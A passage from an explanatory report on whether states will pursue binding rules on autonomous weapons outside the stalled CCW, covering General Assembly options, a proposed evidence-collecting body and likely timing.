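A treaty also seems to influence some states that haven't joined it more than others. The best example of this influence is American restraint on landmines, and the United States had allies in the ban whose opinions it cared about. Neither ban has restrained Russia in Ukraine, so the objection that a treaty would bind only Russia's opponents applies most strongly to this route.

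Even without a treaty, the General Assembly could set up a body to collect evidence on autonomous weapons. In December 2016 it voted, over Russia's opposition, to set up a similar body for crimes in Syria. The new body could examine wreckage and read the code, which only Ukrainian experts are known to have done in the Zaporizhzhia case. Ukraine holds the drones and could give investigators access without Russia's consent. No government is known to have proposed this.

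### Since the conference

No state or campaign group appears to have announced a new treaty process between 21 November and 5 December, though supporters have argued for one. Rauf told the news agency IPS that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to go outside the CCW if it remains blocked. Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether the next two years of drafting produce meaningful results and, if they do not, whether the majority has the political will to leave.

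Two weeks of silence is weak evidence that nothing will happen. Norway acted on the day the CCW failed in 2006, but Canada waited five months after the disappointing mine rules of 1996. Willing states could call a conference at any time. The next regular opportunity to propose negotiations through the General Assembly is in autumn 2027, as its First Committee normally meets in October. If the Assembly then moved as quickly as it did on nuclear weapons, talks could start in early 2028, while the CCW's experts were still drafting.
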